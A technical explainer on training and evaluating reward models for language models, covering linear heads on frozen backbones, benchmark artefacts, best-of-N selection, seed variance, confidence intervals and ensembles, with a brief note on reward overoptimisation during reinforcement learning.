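Reward models normally use the final layer, but an earlier layer is often better for a linear head. *Layer by Layer* (2025) found that some intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly every task in a text-embedding collection, by 2% to 16% on average. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) fitted a linear head to each layer of Qwen 3 0.6B on the Nectar preference dataset. Accuracy rose steeply through the early layers, peaked around layer 15 of 28, and then levelled off or fell slightly. The paper recommends that researchers without validation pairs use a layer between half and two-thirds of the way up.

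Step 4 uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but other losses work too. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* proposes an alternative that works with off-the-shelf binary classifiers, on the grounds that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order.

### Why there is only one solution

With $n$ training pairs and a penalty of strength $\lambda$, logistic regression minimises

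$$L(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\big(1+e^{-w^\top d_i}\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

Write $p_i=1/(1+e^{-w^\top d_i})$ for the probability that the head gives to the label of pair $i$. The matrix of second derivatives is

$$\nabla^2L(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(1-p_i)\,d_id_i^\top+\lambda I .$$

Along any direction $v$ of length 1, the curvature of the loss is $\lambda$ plus the average of $p_i(1-p_i)(v^\top d_i)^2$, which cannot be negative. This curvature is therefore at least $\lambda$ everywhere, so the loss is convex and has exactly one minimum. Gradient descent with a small enough step reaches it from any starting point. Training the backbone as well removes this guarantee, because the difference vectors then change.

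At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives

$$w^*=\frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\,d_i .$$

The solution is a weighted sum of the difference vectors, with the largest weights on the pairs that are hardest for the head to rank correctly. The direction of the reward therefore depends only on the training pairs and how the backbone represents them.

Suppose a backbone has only two activations, the first higher for correct answers and the second higher for longer ones. In training set A, the correct answer is longer in one pair and shorter in the other, so the differences are (1, 1) and (1, −1). In training set B, the correct answer is longer in both pairs, so both differences are (1, 1). With $\lambda=0.1$, the solutions are as follows.

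| Training set | Weights | Margin when the correct answer is slightly longer, (1, ½) | Margin when it is much shorter, (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.63, 0) | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| B | (1.06, 1.06) | 1.60 | −1.06 |

Both heads order their training pairs perfectly, and both would score 100% on a test in which correct answers are slightly longer. Head B fails when the correct answer is much shorter. Rerunning the fit with a hundred seeds would give the same two rows every time.

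The example also shows why the penalty is necessary. Without it, the loss on set A has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the first weight grows. On set B, the weights (3, 0) and (0, 3) would fit equally well, since the pairs don't show whether correctness or length matters. The same problem arises in real heads whenever there are more activations than pairs. If a researcher has 1,000 pairs and 2,048 activations, and no difference vector is a linear combination of the others, some weight vector orders every training pair correctly even if the labels are random, so accuracy on the training pairs can't show whether the head has learned the preferences.

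The guarantee applies to the penalised problem above when it is solved to convergence. Many people train heads with AdamW, the usual optimiser for neural networks, which rescales each weight's step and applies the penalty separately. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives a single-weight example in which AdamW stops at 0.40 or 1.04, depending on how it scales the step. A standard logistic-regression solver avoids this problem.

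### What the accuracy of a linear head measures

A linear head's test accuracy shows how well one direction in one layer's activations, fitted to one set of pairs, orders another set. If it is high, the backbone already encodes something that separates chosen from rejected answers, and does so in a form that a weighted sum can read. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025), for instance, a linear classifier separated correct from incorrect solutions to mathematics problems with about 80% accuracy at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. (This is accuracy on single solutions, so it isn't comparable with accuracy on pairs, and guessing would score above 50% if one class were more common.)

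A low score is harder to interpret. The backbone may not represent the distinction, or it may represent it in another layer or in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. The dataset may also have too few pairs or too many wrong labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* found that changing the dataset affected accuracy far more than using a backbone that had already gone through preference training. *OR Else* (2026) trained a small neural network of about a million weights on top of a frozen, compressed Llama 3.2 1B, using 8,000 pairs. The network reached only 60% to 61% accuracy on those same pairs. All the paper's policy-optimisation runs then used it as their reward. Accuracy that low on training data could come from the labels, the layer, the compression or the optimiser settings, and we cannot tell which from the accuracy alone.

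The score of a linear head also does not measure how well the same backbone could judge answers in other ways. Li and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-VL 32B, a model that reads images and text. A linear head on it averaged 59.9% across four tasks in MMRB2, a benchmark for such models. When they prompted the unmodified model to compare the two answers, it scored 64.6%.

### Frozen and trained backbones compared

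In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) compared a frozen Gemma 2B backbone with a trained one at three training set sizes. The pairs came from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. The researchers tested on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two outside sources, HHH Alignment (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) and human judgements of answers to MT-Bench questions.

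| Training pairs | Backbone | Unified-Feedback (%) | HHH Alignment (%) | MT-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Trained | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Trained | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Trained | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |

With 8,000 pairs, the trained backbone scored 3.9 points higher than the frozen one on familiar data but 3.7 points lower on HHH Alignment. With 40,000 or more, it scored higher on every test. Increasing the data fiftyfold raised the frozen model's score on Unified-Feedback by only 1.6 points, compared with 6.0 for the trained model. By 40,000 pairs, the linear head had learned about as much as it could from the frozen model's fixed activations.

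Yang and colleagues attribute the result at 8,000 pairs to feature distortion. The head starts with random weights, so its early gradients push the backbone's activations in directions that have little to do with quality, and a small dataset cannot correct this. They say the outside tests confirm this explanation, but only HHH Alignment does, since the two models are level on MT-Bench. Their own method, which trains the backbone while preserving its ability to generate text, provides better evidence. With 8,000 pairs it scored 69.0%, 71.9% and 69.8% on the three tests, higher than both alternatives on each. The improvement on unfamiliar data seems to come from protecting the activations, which freezing does only crudely.

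The comparison in the table is less clean than it looks. The trained models used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of updating the original weights. The frozen model's head is described as nonlinear in the paper's main text, but according to an appendix, all the baselines had linear heads. Each cell also gives only one figure, with no measure of variation between runs.

*GRAM* (2025) also found mixed results when it froze only part of the model. Freezing raised an 8-billion-parameter reward model's RewardBench score by 2.6 points but lowered its accuracy on familiar data by 1.4 points. A 3-billion-parameter model showed no similar gain.

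In the main comparison in *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) used Gemma 2B as the backbone for both approaches. They trained small neural networks and decision-tree models on its frozen activations and compared these with a LoRA-trained version. An existing reward model labelled between 500 and 10,000 pairs, with simulated error rates from about 5% to about 45%. When labels were scarce or unreliable, the frozen approach did as well as the LoRA-trained model or better. It also did about as well on harmlessness prompts, but it did worse on helpfulness prompts because the LoRA-trained model gained more from additional and cleaner labels.

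They also report that the frozen approach consistently beat a fully trained GPT-2. This is little evidence about freezing, since GPT-2 is a much weaker language model than Gemma 2B. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, make the same flawed comparison. Their linear model reached 66% on HH-RLHF, against 62% for a fully trained GPT-2. But their default activations come from bge-large-en-v1.5, a model built to produce text embeddings, so the four-point difference could come entirely from the better backbone. To find out what training the backbone contributes, they would also have to put a linear head on a frozen GPT-2 or fully train the embedding model. Their result does support their more modest claim that a linear reward captures a useful part of these preferences.

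### A reward model trained on edited captions

In the most informative study of frozen backbones, published in October 2026, Li and colleagues trained linear heads on four sizes of Qwen3-VL without any human preference labels. In each pair, the chosen answer is an existing image caption and the rejected answer is usually the same caption with something changed, such as a red fence becoming blue. The head averages the activations over the answer's tokens. On VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,247 pairs about images, the head on the largest backbone scored 72.4%, compared with a published 65.8% for GPT-4o.

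The choice of layer affected accuracy, but the size of the effect varied by benchmark and backbone. On the 4-billion-parameter backbone, moving the head from the last layer to one six layers lower raised accuracy on another benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, from 57.5% to 63.3% across the five categories that the team considered suitable for comparing heads. The team had chosen the layer on that same benchmark, so the 5.8-point gain is probably an overestimate. On VL-RewardBench, which the team had not used to choose the layer, the gain was 2.1 points with the same backbone and only 0.4 points with one from another family, GLM-4.1V-9B.

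To find the best layer, the team first briefly trained heads on stored activations from every layer. In these runs, last-token pooling came first at three of the four model sizes, but it scored 7.5 points lower than averaging in the one full-length run that tested it. A researcher who screens layers this way should therefore repeat the comparison on the best few candidates with the final training recipe.

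Training settings had little effect on the results. Li and colleagues tried 540 combinations of learning rate, penalty strength and a factor that multiplies the margin in the loss. All 540 heads ordered at least 99.5% of pairs correctly on data like their training data, and choosing among them by their results on other data changed the benchmark score by 0.03 points. With the activations already stored, the whole grid took about nine minutes on a GPU. Li and colleagues acknowledge that convexity explains only part of this. The learning rate cannot move the minimum of a convex problem, but the penalty and the margin factor change the problem itself, so their small effect is an experimental finding.

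Accuracy on pairs like the training pairs also poorly predicted the benchmark score. A head on the 2-billion-parameter backbone got 82.0% of such pairs right when the rejected caption had one changed word, and 99.6% when every colour, number and spatial word was changed. Its overall score on Multimodal RewardBench rose only from 67.3% to 68.1%.

The next comparison used 15,000 pairs from edited captions and 15,000 from RLAIF-V, a curated set of AI-labelled pairs. The VL-RewardBench column leaves out 326 items that overlap with RLAIF-V.

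| Training pairs | Backbone (2 billion parameters) | Multimodal RewardBench, overall (%) | Five categories (%) | VL-RewardBench, no overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited captions | Frozen | 67.3 | 57.4 | 74.7 |
| RLAIF-V | Frozen | 57.7 | 54.4 | 67.2 |
| RLAIF-V | Trained | 68.6 | 61.3 | 72.7 |

With frozen backbones, the edited captions look like much better training data than the curated pairs. Training the backbone on the curated pairs adds 10.9 points overall and puts them ahead of the edited captions on Multimodal RewardBench. A researcher who tested only frozen backbones would have wrongly concluded that the curated pairs were of little use for training, because the head could not learn what they offered without changes to the backbone. In an earlier series of runs, full training on edited captions reached only 58.2% overall. If the settings were comparable, unfreezing the backbone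 helps with the curated pairs but hurts with the edited captions. Each row is a single run, and the edited captions contain more than twice as many tokens as the curated answers, so the exact gaps are weaker evidence than the size of the change.

### Heads that tie on a benchmark

Li and colleagues also trained two heads on different subsets of the same edited captions. They used CLIP, a model that rates how well a caption matches an image, to rank the edits by how much each one lowered the rating. One head learned from the quarter of edits with the largest drop and the other from the quarter with the smallest.

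The two heads scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench. They scored 72.0% and 78.4% on the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench, which test whether a reward model notices claims that the image doesn't support. The first head did better on VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs, scoring 63.4% to the second's 56.8%. The 6.4-point hallucination gap rests on 749 pairs and is hard to attribute to chance. The reasoning gap is about the same size but less certain, because it rests on only 317 pairs. A smaller version of the hallucination gap also appeared on the 4-billion-parameter backbone.

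It is less clear what the two heads learned differently. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and these captions average 150 words. In 43% of the pairs the edit came after that limit, and the quarter with the smallest drop consists of such pairs. The heads may differ because one learned from edits near the start of a caption and the other from edits near the end. Whatever the reason, choosing between them using the benchmark they tied on would be close to random, even though the choice would make a considerable difference to hallucination.

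A head can consistently learn to score answers by the wrong feature, such as length. On the benchmark's safety category, the head on the 2-billion-parameter backbone scored 99.8%, and the head on the 8-billion-parameter backbone, trained by the same recipe, scored 18.7%. These scores have little to do with safety, because answer length predicts the label in this category and the two heads had learned opposite preferences about length. In a set of shorter runs, the correlation between score and length was −0.57 for the smaller model and +0.44 for the larger. Most of the edits in the training pairs leave a caption's length unchanged, so the pairs did little to determine whether a head would prefer longer or shorter answers.

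Safety scores in those shorter runs varied little across eight seeds, at 96.7% ± 0.7 for the smaller backbone and 56.9% ± 1.3 for the larger. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but it is no evidence that the scores measure safety. The artefact also changed which model looked better. The smaller one leads by 70.8% to 65.9% overall, but the larger one leads by 65.8% to 60.2% on the five categories the team used for comparisons.

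The team deliberately produced an even clearer failure by training a head to prefer captions written by people to the policy's own captions of the same images. The head scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. It had apparently learned to recognise human writing, which doesn't help it choose between two answers written by models.

### Choosing among a policy's own answers

Li and colleagues then used their heads for best-of-16, with Qwen3-VL models as the policy. On 500 hard questions about images, they compared the heads with a majority vote among the 16 answers and with an untrained judge, which picks the answer that a language model considers most probable. For answers from the 8-billion-parameter policy, the accuracy of the selected answer was:

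| Selection method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.8 |
| Head on the 8-billion-parameter backbone | 74.0 |
| Untrained judge | 76.0 |
| Head on the 2-billion-parameter backbone | 77.6 |
| Always picking a correct answer if there is one | 88.4 |

The smaller head did better than the larger one here, although the larger one scores higher on VL-RewardBench. Neither head was clearly better than the untrained judge. On two standard question sets, MathVista and MMMU, majority vote beat the heads by 1.4 to 3.8 points. The team concludes that a head's usefulness depends mainly on whether the policy's most common answer is already reliable, which no reward-model benchmark measures.

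For captions, the heads gave no improvement. Without selection, 34.6% of the smaller policy's captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 37.6% when the 8-billion-parameter head chose among 16. Yet when the team added a copy of a caption with one planted error to the pool, the heads ranked the original above the copy at least 93% of the time. The heads had learned to detect edits but could not identify the most accurate of 16 unedited captions.

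The team therefore retrained the head on the policy's own answers. Simple programs checked these answers, and each of the 3,462 new pairs contained a correct and an incorrect answer to the same prompt. Selecting captions with the retrained head reduced the share with an invented object by 5.1 percentage points compared with no selection (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1), and by 4.1 points on caption prompts left out of its training. The retrained head scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, down from 67.9% for the head it replaced, so choosing between them by benchmark score would have meant picking the worse one for this task.

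The paper's abstract overstates the drop in scores by saying that the new head does worse on every reward benchmark. On the reasoning part of MMRB2 it scored slightly higher, 53.9% against 53.3%. On the 4-billion-parameter backbone, a head that continued training from the old one gained a point on VL-RewardBench. The same kind of check supplied the training labels and measured the improvement in captions. The captions mention fewer absent objects, but they may not be more accurate in other respects. Better selection also does not automatically produce a better policy. When the team trained the 2-billion-parameter policy with DPO on pairs of its own answers, randomly chosen pairs reduced invented objects about as much as pairs labelled by the checking programs.

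### Comparing methods on frozen activations

Sun and colleagues make the strongest case for doing reward-model research on frozen activations, mostly because it saves computing time. Training on 10,000 examples and evaluating on 4,000 took 28 seconds on an ordinary processor for a small neural network and 8 seconds for a decision-tree model, compared with 4,755 seconds on a GPU for a LoRA-trained Gemma 2B. The first two times exclude the initial run of the backbone, but researchers need to do that only once and can share the results. Evaluation is also faster. They estimate that a best-of-500 test with three language models and two datasets requires 6 million passes through a conventional reward model, or over 100 GPU hours. With stored activations, it usually takes less than a minute.

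Training only a linear head takes less compute, so experiments can be repeated many more times. To check an earlier finding that averaging several reward models reduces overoptimisation, they trained and evaluated 12,000 models in under a day on one 128-core machine without GPUs. The setups covered two types of model, two tasks, three language models, four levels of label quality and five amounts of data, with five independent runs. The results confirmed the earlier finding, though averaging helped less when labels were nearly perfect. Few groups could run anything similar with full training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* also updates only the reward head during reinforcement learning, because updating the whole reward model would take too much compute.

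Sun and colleagues concede that training the language model can give better results when labels are plentiful and clear. They note that much of deep learning's success has come from training whole systems end to end, and that falling computing costs may make their proposal obsolete. They also point out that current activations are optimised for generating text, and call for research on embeddings designed for reward modelling. The reward models they trained on frozen activations were small neural networks and decision trees, so the guarantee of a single solution doesn't apply. Even so, their results varied much less between runs than with trained language models.

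Freezing the language model can also change how much a method appears to help. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) tested a penalty that pushes most of the head's weights to exactly zero. In theory, the error of an ordinary linear head grows with $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of activations and $n$ is the number of pairs. If only $k$ of the activations matter, the best achievable error falls from order $d/n$ to order $k\log(d/k)/n$. On a frozen Llama 3.2 1B, with 2,048 activations, the penalty improved accuracy by at least 3%. When the whole model was trained, it improved accuracy by 0.9%. Reporting only the frozen result would therefore mislead readers about the penalty's effect on an ordinary reward model. Even the frozen gain may overstate the penalty's value, because the baseline had no such penalty and some training sets contained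 as few as 800 pairs, where any sensible penalty should help.

Frozen activations work best for questions about the head and the training pairs, such as which layer to read, how many pairs a linear head needs or what happens when some labels are wrong. Refitting the head takes little compute, so a researcher should refit it on a hundred random resamples of the training prompts to see how much the result depends on which pairs are in the dataset. Repeating the fit with different seeds isn't useful, because the seed has no effect on a convex problem solved to convergence. When the whole model is trained, the seed also adds variation.

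For claims about full training, frozen heads are useful mainly for narrowing down the options. A researcher can try twenty datasets or losses on a frozen backbone, then train the whole model with the best two or three and the baseline, using several seeds for each. It also helps to include an option that did badly with the frozen backbone if there is some reason to expect better from full training, as there would have been for the curated pairs in Li and colleagues' study. Some methods cannot be screened this way. A method that protects the backbone's activations during training has no effect when they are frozen, and an implicit reward exists only once the policy has changed.

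## Measuring variation between seeds and between test items

A reward model that scores 78% on one test might score 76% on a different set of pairs from the same source, or 77% after retraining with another seed. Anyone who claims that one reward model or training method beats another needs to know how large these changes usually are. Repeating a measurement shows only the variation from whatever changed between repeats.

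| Source of variation | What the researcher repeats | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | The scoring, on new or resampled items | The trained model |
| Fine-tuning seed | Reward-model training | Backbone, training pairs, test items |
| Pretraining seed | Pretraining, then reward-model training | Recipe, training pairs, test items |
| Sampling at inference | The judge's verdicts | The judge, test items |

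Sampling at inference adds variation only for judges that generate text. A reward model with a linear head returns the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, while a judge that samples its text can give different verdicts on the same pair. Suppose a judge's verdict is a coin toss on 200 of 1,000 pairs and never changes on the rest. Its accuracy then has a standard deviation of 0.7 points across runs. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, reports standard deviations between 0.5 and 5.6 points across repeated evaluations of the same checkpoints, and warns that these figures do not estimate the variation between training seeds.

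Policy training also has its own seed. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) presents a reward model for images and repeats the policy's reinforcement learning with three seeds. The gain on one image-editing benchmark was 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.06. But the three runs apparently used the same trained reward model, so they don't show how much retraining that model would change the gain.

### Item-sampling error

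The pairs in a test are a sample from all the pairs that its builders could have collected. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent items right, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The Precise Instruction Following domain of RewardBench 2 has 160 prompts. A model that scores 45% there has a standard error of 3.9 points, so a 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors on either side) runs from about 37% to 53%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

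Small test sets can give misleading scores. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, one version of a search agent scored 66.7% on a set of about 36 trivia questions but only 55.6% on a set of 500. When accuracy is near 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 16 points in each direction with 36 questions, 4.4 points with 500, and 3.1 points with 1,000.

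To find the error of an average over several domains, the researcher has to combine the domains' errors. Here is the calculation for an invented mid-range model on RewardBench 2.

| Domain | Prompts | Score (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 75 | 2.0 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 45 | 3.9 |
| Math | 183 | 65 | 3.5 |
| Safety | 450 | 90 | 1.4 |
| Focus | 495 | 90 | 1.3 |
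| Ties | 102 | 75 | 4.3 |

The average is 73.3%. Its standard error is about 1.2 points, calculated by summing the squared standard errors of the six domains, taking the square root and dividing by six. The 95% interval is about 2.4 points either way. This calculation treats Ties as a plain accuracy, which is an approximation because Ties has a two-part scoring rule. The three smallest domains contain 24% of the prompts but contribute 86% of the variance, because the average gives every domain equal weight.

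The formula also assumes that the items are independent. RM-Bench makes nine pairs from each prompt, and a reward model that gets one of them wrong will often get others from the same prompt wrong too. Counting them as nine separate items can make the standard error as small as a third of what it should be. The usual remedy is a bootstrap over prompts. The researcher randomly draws as many prompts as the original test contains, with replacement, keeps all their pairs, and recalculates the score. After several thousand rounds, the range containing the middle 95% of the scores is the 95% confidence interval.

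Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *VANTAGE-Bench*, a benchmark of video and image understanding. For object tracking, they resampled whole tracked objects because neighbouring video frames are strongly correlated. Their typical 95% interval was ±1.0 point on a task with 3,276 items and ±7.5 points on one with 163.

### Comparing two models on the same pairs

Suppose a new reward model scores 78% on 1,000 pairs and the old one scores 75% on the same pairs. Many of these pairs are easy for both models or hard for both, and only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong can show which is better. If the models had been tested on separate sets of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference would be 1.9 points and a 3-point lead would be inconclusive, but that standard error doesn't apply to a shared set.

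| | Old model right | Old model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **New model right** | 720 | 60 |
| **New model wrong** | 30 | 190 |

If the two models were equally good, each would be expected to win about half of the 90 disagreements. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from that. Write $b$ for the number of pairs that only the new model gets right and $c$ for the number that only the old one gets right:

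$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{60-30}{\sqrt{90}}=3.2.$$

A split this uneven would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. The standard error of the difference is 0.9 points, half of what the separate-test calculation gave, and the 95% interval for the improvement is about 1 to 5 points.

A researcher needs both models' results on every item, because the two accuracies alone don't determine this result. If the new model had won 180 disagreements and lost 150, the scores would still be 78% and 75%, but $z$ would be 1.65, and chance would produce a gap at least this large about 10% of the time.

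Total scores alone are sometimes enough to show that a result is inconclusive. Verma describes a trained model that scored 90.5% against the base model's 89.5%, and calculates the standard error for tests of 200 questions. On a test of that size, the lead would be two answers. Even if the models disagreed on only two questions, one or the other would get both right by chance half the time.

For an average such as the RewardBench 2 score, a paired bootstrap does the same job. The researcher resamples prompts within each domain, calculates both models' averages on the same resampled prompts, and records the difference. This comparison is more precise than checking whether two separate intervals overlap. Bhat and colleagues recommend their item-level intervals for comparing models, but they evaluated all 17 models on the same test, so paired intervals would probably distinguish some models that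 the published intervals cannot.

### Twenty-five reward models with nearly equal accuracy

A paired test can establish that one trained reward model beats another on a population of pairs, but it cannot show whether the result would hold if both were retrained. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined this question in an early study, *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining data. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model with five seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

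The tasks were judging summaries of Reddit posts, judging an assistant's replies in Anthropic's helpfulness data, and checking whether a news summary is consistent with its article. The third task used labels on single examples instead of preference pairs. The table shows mean accuracy on validation data and the standard deviation across the 25 models.

| Backbone parameters | Reddit summaries (%) | Helpfulness (%) | Factual consistency (%) |
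|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

By accuracy, the models in each cell are nearly interchangeable. Eisenstein and colleagues then had them choose among new answers sampled from a policy. For Reddit summaries and the largest reward models, two reward models picked the same answer this often:

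| Candidate answers | Different pretraining seeds (%) | Same pretraining seed (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78 | 86 | 50 |
| 4 | 62 | 74 | 25 |
| 16 | 40 | 57 | 6 |
| 64 | 26 | 43 | 2 |

Across all three sizes and both preference tasks, models with different pretraining seeds agreed on the best of 16 answers only 39% to 45% of the time, compared with 55% to 70% for models that shared a pretraining seed. A developer who retrained the reward model from a different pretraining run would therefore give users a different answer to more than half of all prompts, even though test accuracy would barely change.

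Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification, a term from earlier work on machine learning in general. A training procedure is underspecified if it reliably produces models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but differently on other data. Many reward functions fit the preference pairs about equally well, and the seed influences which one training finds.

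Their explanation is that the reward models agree on familiar data and diverge on the policy's answers. The accuracy figures support only part of this, because two models can both score 71% while misranking different pairs. Some of the disagreement may therefore already exist on the validation pairs. The row for two candidates is in effect a test on on-policy pairs, and models with different pretraining seeds order 22% of those pairs differently. With more candidates, the models have more chances to rank different answers first.

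The choice of seed also affects the scores that selected answers receive. With the largest reward models and 64 candidate summaries, the selected summary's average score from the reward model that chose it rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Other reward models with the same pretraining seed gave those summaries 2.63, and models with different pretraining seeds gave them 2.35. Checking a policy with another reward model built on the same backbone will therefore tend to overestimate the improvement. During reinforcement learning on the summary task, the reward models' rankings of the policy's answers also became less similar, especially when the penalty for drifting from the reference policy was weak.

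### Combining reward models that disagree

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models that differed in either their pretraining seed or only their fine-tuning seed. On Reddit summaries, they used the largest reward models to choose the highest-scoring of 64 summaries from the policy, then measured how often a separate, larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than an ordinary one from the policy. The rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with the average of five fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% with the average of five pretraining seeds.

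In reinforcement learning the differences could be much larger. Eisenstein and colleagues weakened the drift penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 for helpfulness with the smallest reward models, and measured the change in the larger reward model's average score for the policy's answers.

| Reward used in training | Penalty 0.05 | Penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Average of five fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 0.04 |
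| Average of five pretraining seeds | 1.75 | 1.22 |

All three policies got worse through overoptimisation, but the decline was smaller with the ensemble that used different pretraining seeds. The larger reward model had learned from the same preference data as the others and could share their errors, so the researchers also used a prompted language model, PaLM 2, as a judge for the largest reward models. For best-of-N, it rated single reward models significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. Its ratings showed a significant advantage for different pretraining seeds only on summaries.

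An ensemble cannot cancel an error that all its members share. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data contained lists, with no clear difference between chosen and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, both when the ensemble supplied the reward and when three of its five members were each used alone. Agreement within an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that a score is right, particularly for answers unlike the training data.

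The study's reward models are small by today's standards, and its reported spread in accuracy pools the two kinds of seed, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. Few developers can afford to pretrain a modern backbone five times. Training reward models on several public backbones is an alternative, but those backbones differ in much more than their seed.

### Ten heads on one backbone

Full retraining takes a lot of compute, so some researchers build an ensemble from parts of a single model. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan report large disagreements among ten "independently trained" reward models in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*. Their *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports results from the same ten models, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

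The ten models are much less independent than the description suggests. The team trained one complete reward model based on Gemma 2B, stopping early, and then attached nine more linear heads. They froze the backbone and trained all ten heads for half a pass through the same set of about 50,000 pairs. The models therefore share every weight except the 2,048 in each head, and the ensemble cannot show how much retraining the backbone would change the result.

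For each item in RewardBench, the team calculated the variance of the ten scores for the chosen answer and of the ten margins.

| RewardBench category | Mean variance of the chosen answer's score | Mean variance of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Chat Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If the heads' errors on the two answers were unrelated, the margin between the answers' scores would vary more across heads than a single score does. In Reasoning, the margin has about one-fiftieth of a single score's variance, so nearly all of the disagreement there is an offset that moves both scores together and doesn't affect which answer wins. The team acknowledges this and treats the remaining variance as real disagreement about preferences. Some of it may be, but heads can give different margins, such as 2 and 6, and still prefer the same answer.

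The way the team trained the heads probably explains the offsets. The Bradley-Terry loss does not fix the zero point of the scores, so a random offset in a head's starting weights can remain after training. With a penalty and training to convergence, all ten heads would have ended up the same, so the spread among them largely reflects their starting weights and how soon training stopped. This matters for the method proposed in 2025, which uses the variance of the raw scores to measure uncertainty during PPO. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with the offset by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero, because a median or minimum across reward models is meaningless if each has its own zero point.

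### How many seeds a comparison needs

A comparison of training methods uses each method's average over several seeds. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a method's accuracy between seeds, and suppose it is the same for both methods. With $n$ seeds each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ 80% of the time with a two-sided test at the 5% level, $\Delta$ must be about $1.96+0.84$ standard errors. The 1.96 sets the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 leaves enough room above it for four experiments in five to pass. Solving for $n$ gives

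$$n\approx 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2\approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 .$$

The 770-million-parameter reward models for Reddit summaries had a spread of 0.7 points. At that spread, detecting a 1-point difference takes about 8 seeds per method, and detecting a half-point difference takes about 31. The formula assumes $\sigma$ is known, and estimating it from the same runs adds about one seed to each figure. With three seeds per method, a researcher can reliably detect only differences of about 2 points or more.

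Policy training can need far more seeds. Verma reports a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds of his reinforcement learning runs. The formula then gives 16 seeds per method for a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and nearly 100 for a 2-point gain.

The result is only as accurate as the estimate of $\sigma$, which Verma stresses must come from separate training runs. Variation between checkpoints of one run and item-sampling error on one test do not measure variation between runs. A few separate runs still give only a very rough estimate. If five seeds have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.4 to 2.0 points, assuming normally distributed scores. The number of seeds needed to detect a 1-point difference could then be anywhere from 3 to 64.

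*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning in simulated environments, shows how quickly uncertainty falls with more seeds. Averaged over its tasks, the 95% interval for a method's final score was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. The paper concludes that seeds beyond the fifth add little on most tasks. That advice suits large differences between methods, but an interval of ±22% is too wide to confirm a gain of 1 or 2%.

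Part of the spread between seeds comes from the limited number of test pairs. If two training runs would have equal accuracy on an unlimited supply of pairs but give different answers on 10% of them, the difference between their scores on a test of 1,000 pairs has a standard deviation of 1 point, or about 0.7 points per run. A test of 4,000 pairs would halve both figures. When scoring takes little compute and training takes a lot, adding test pairs can therefore reduce the number of seeds required.

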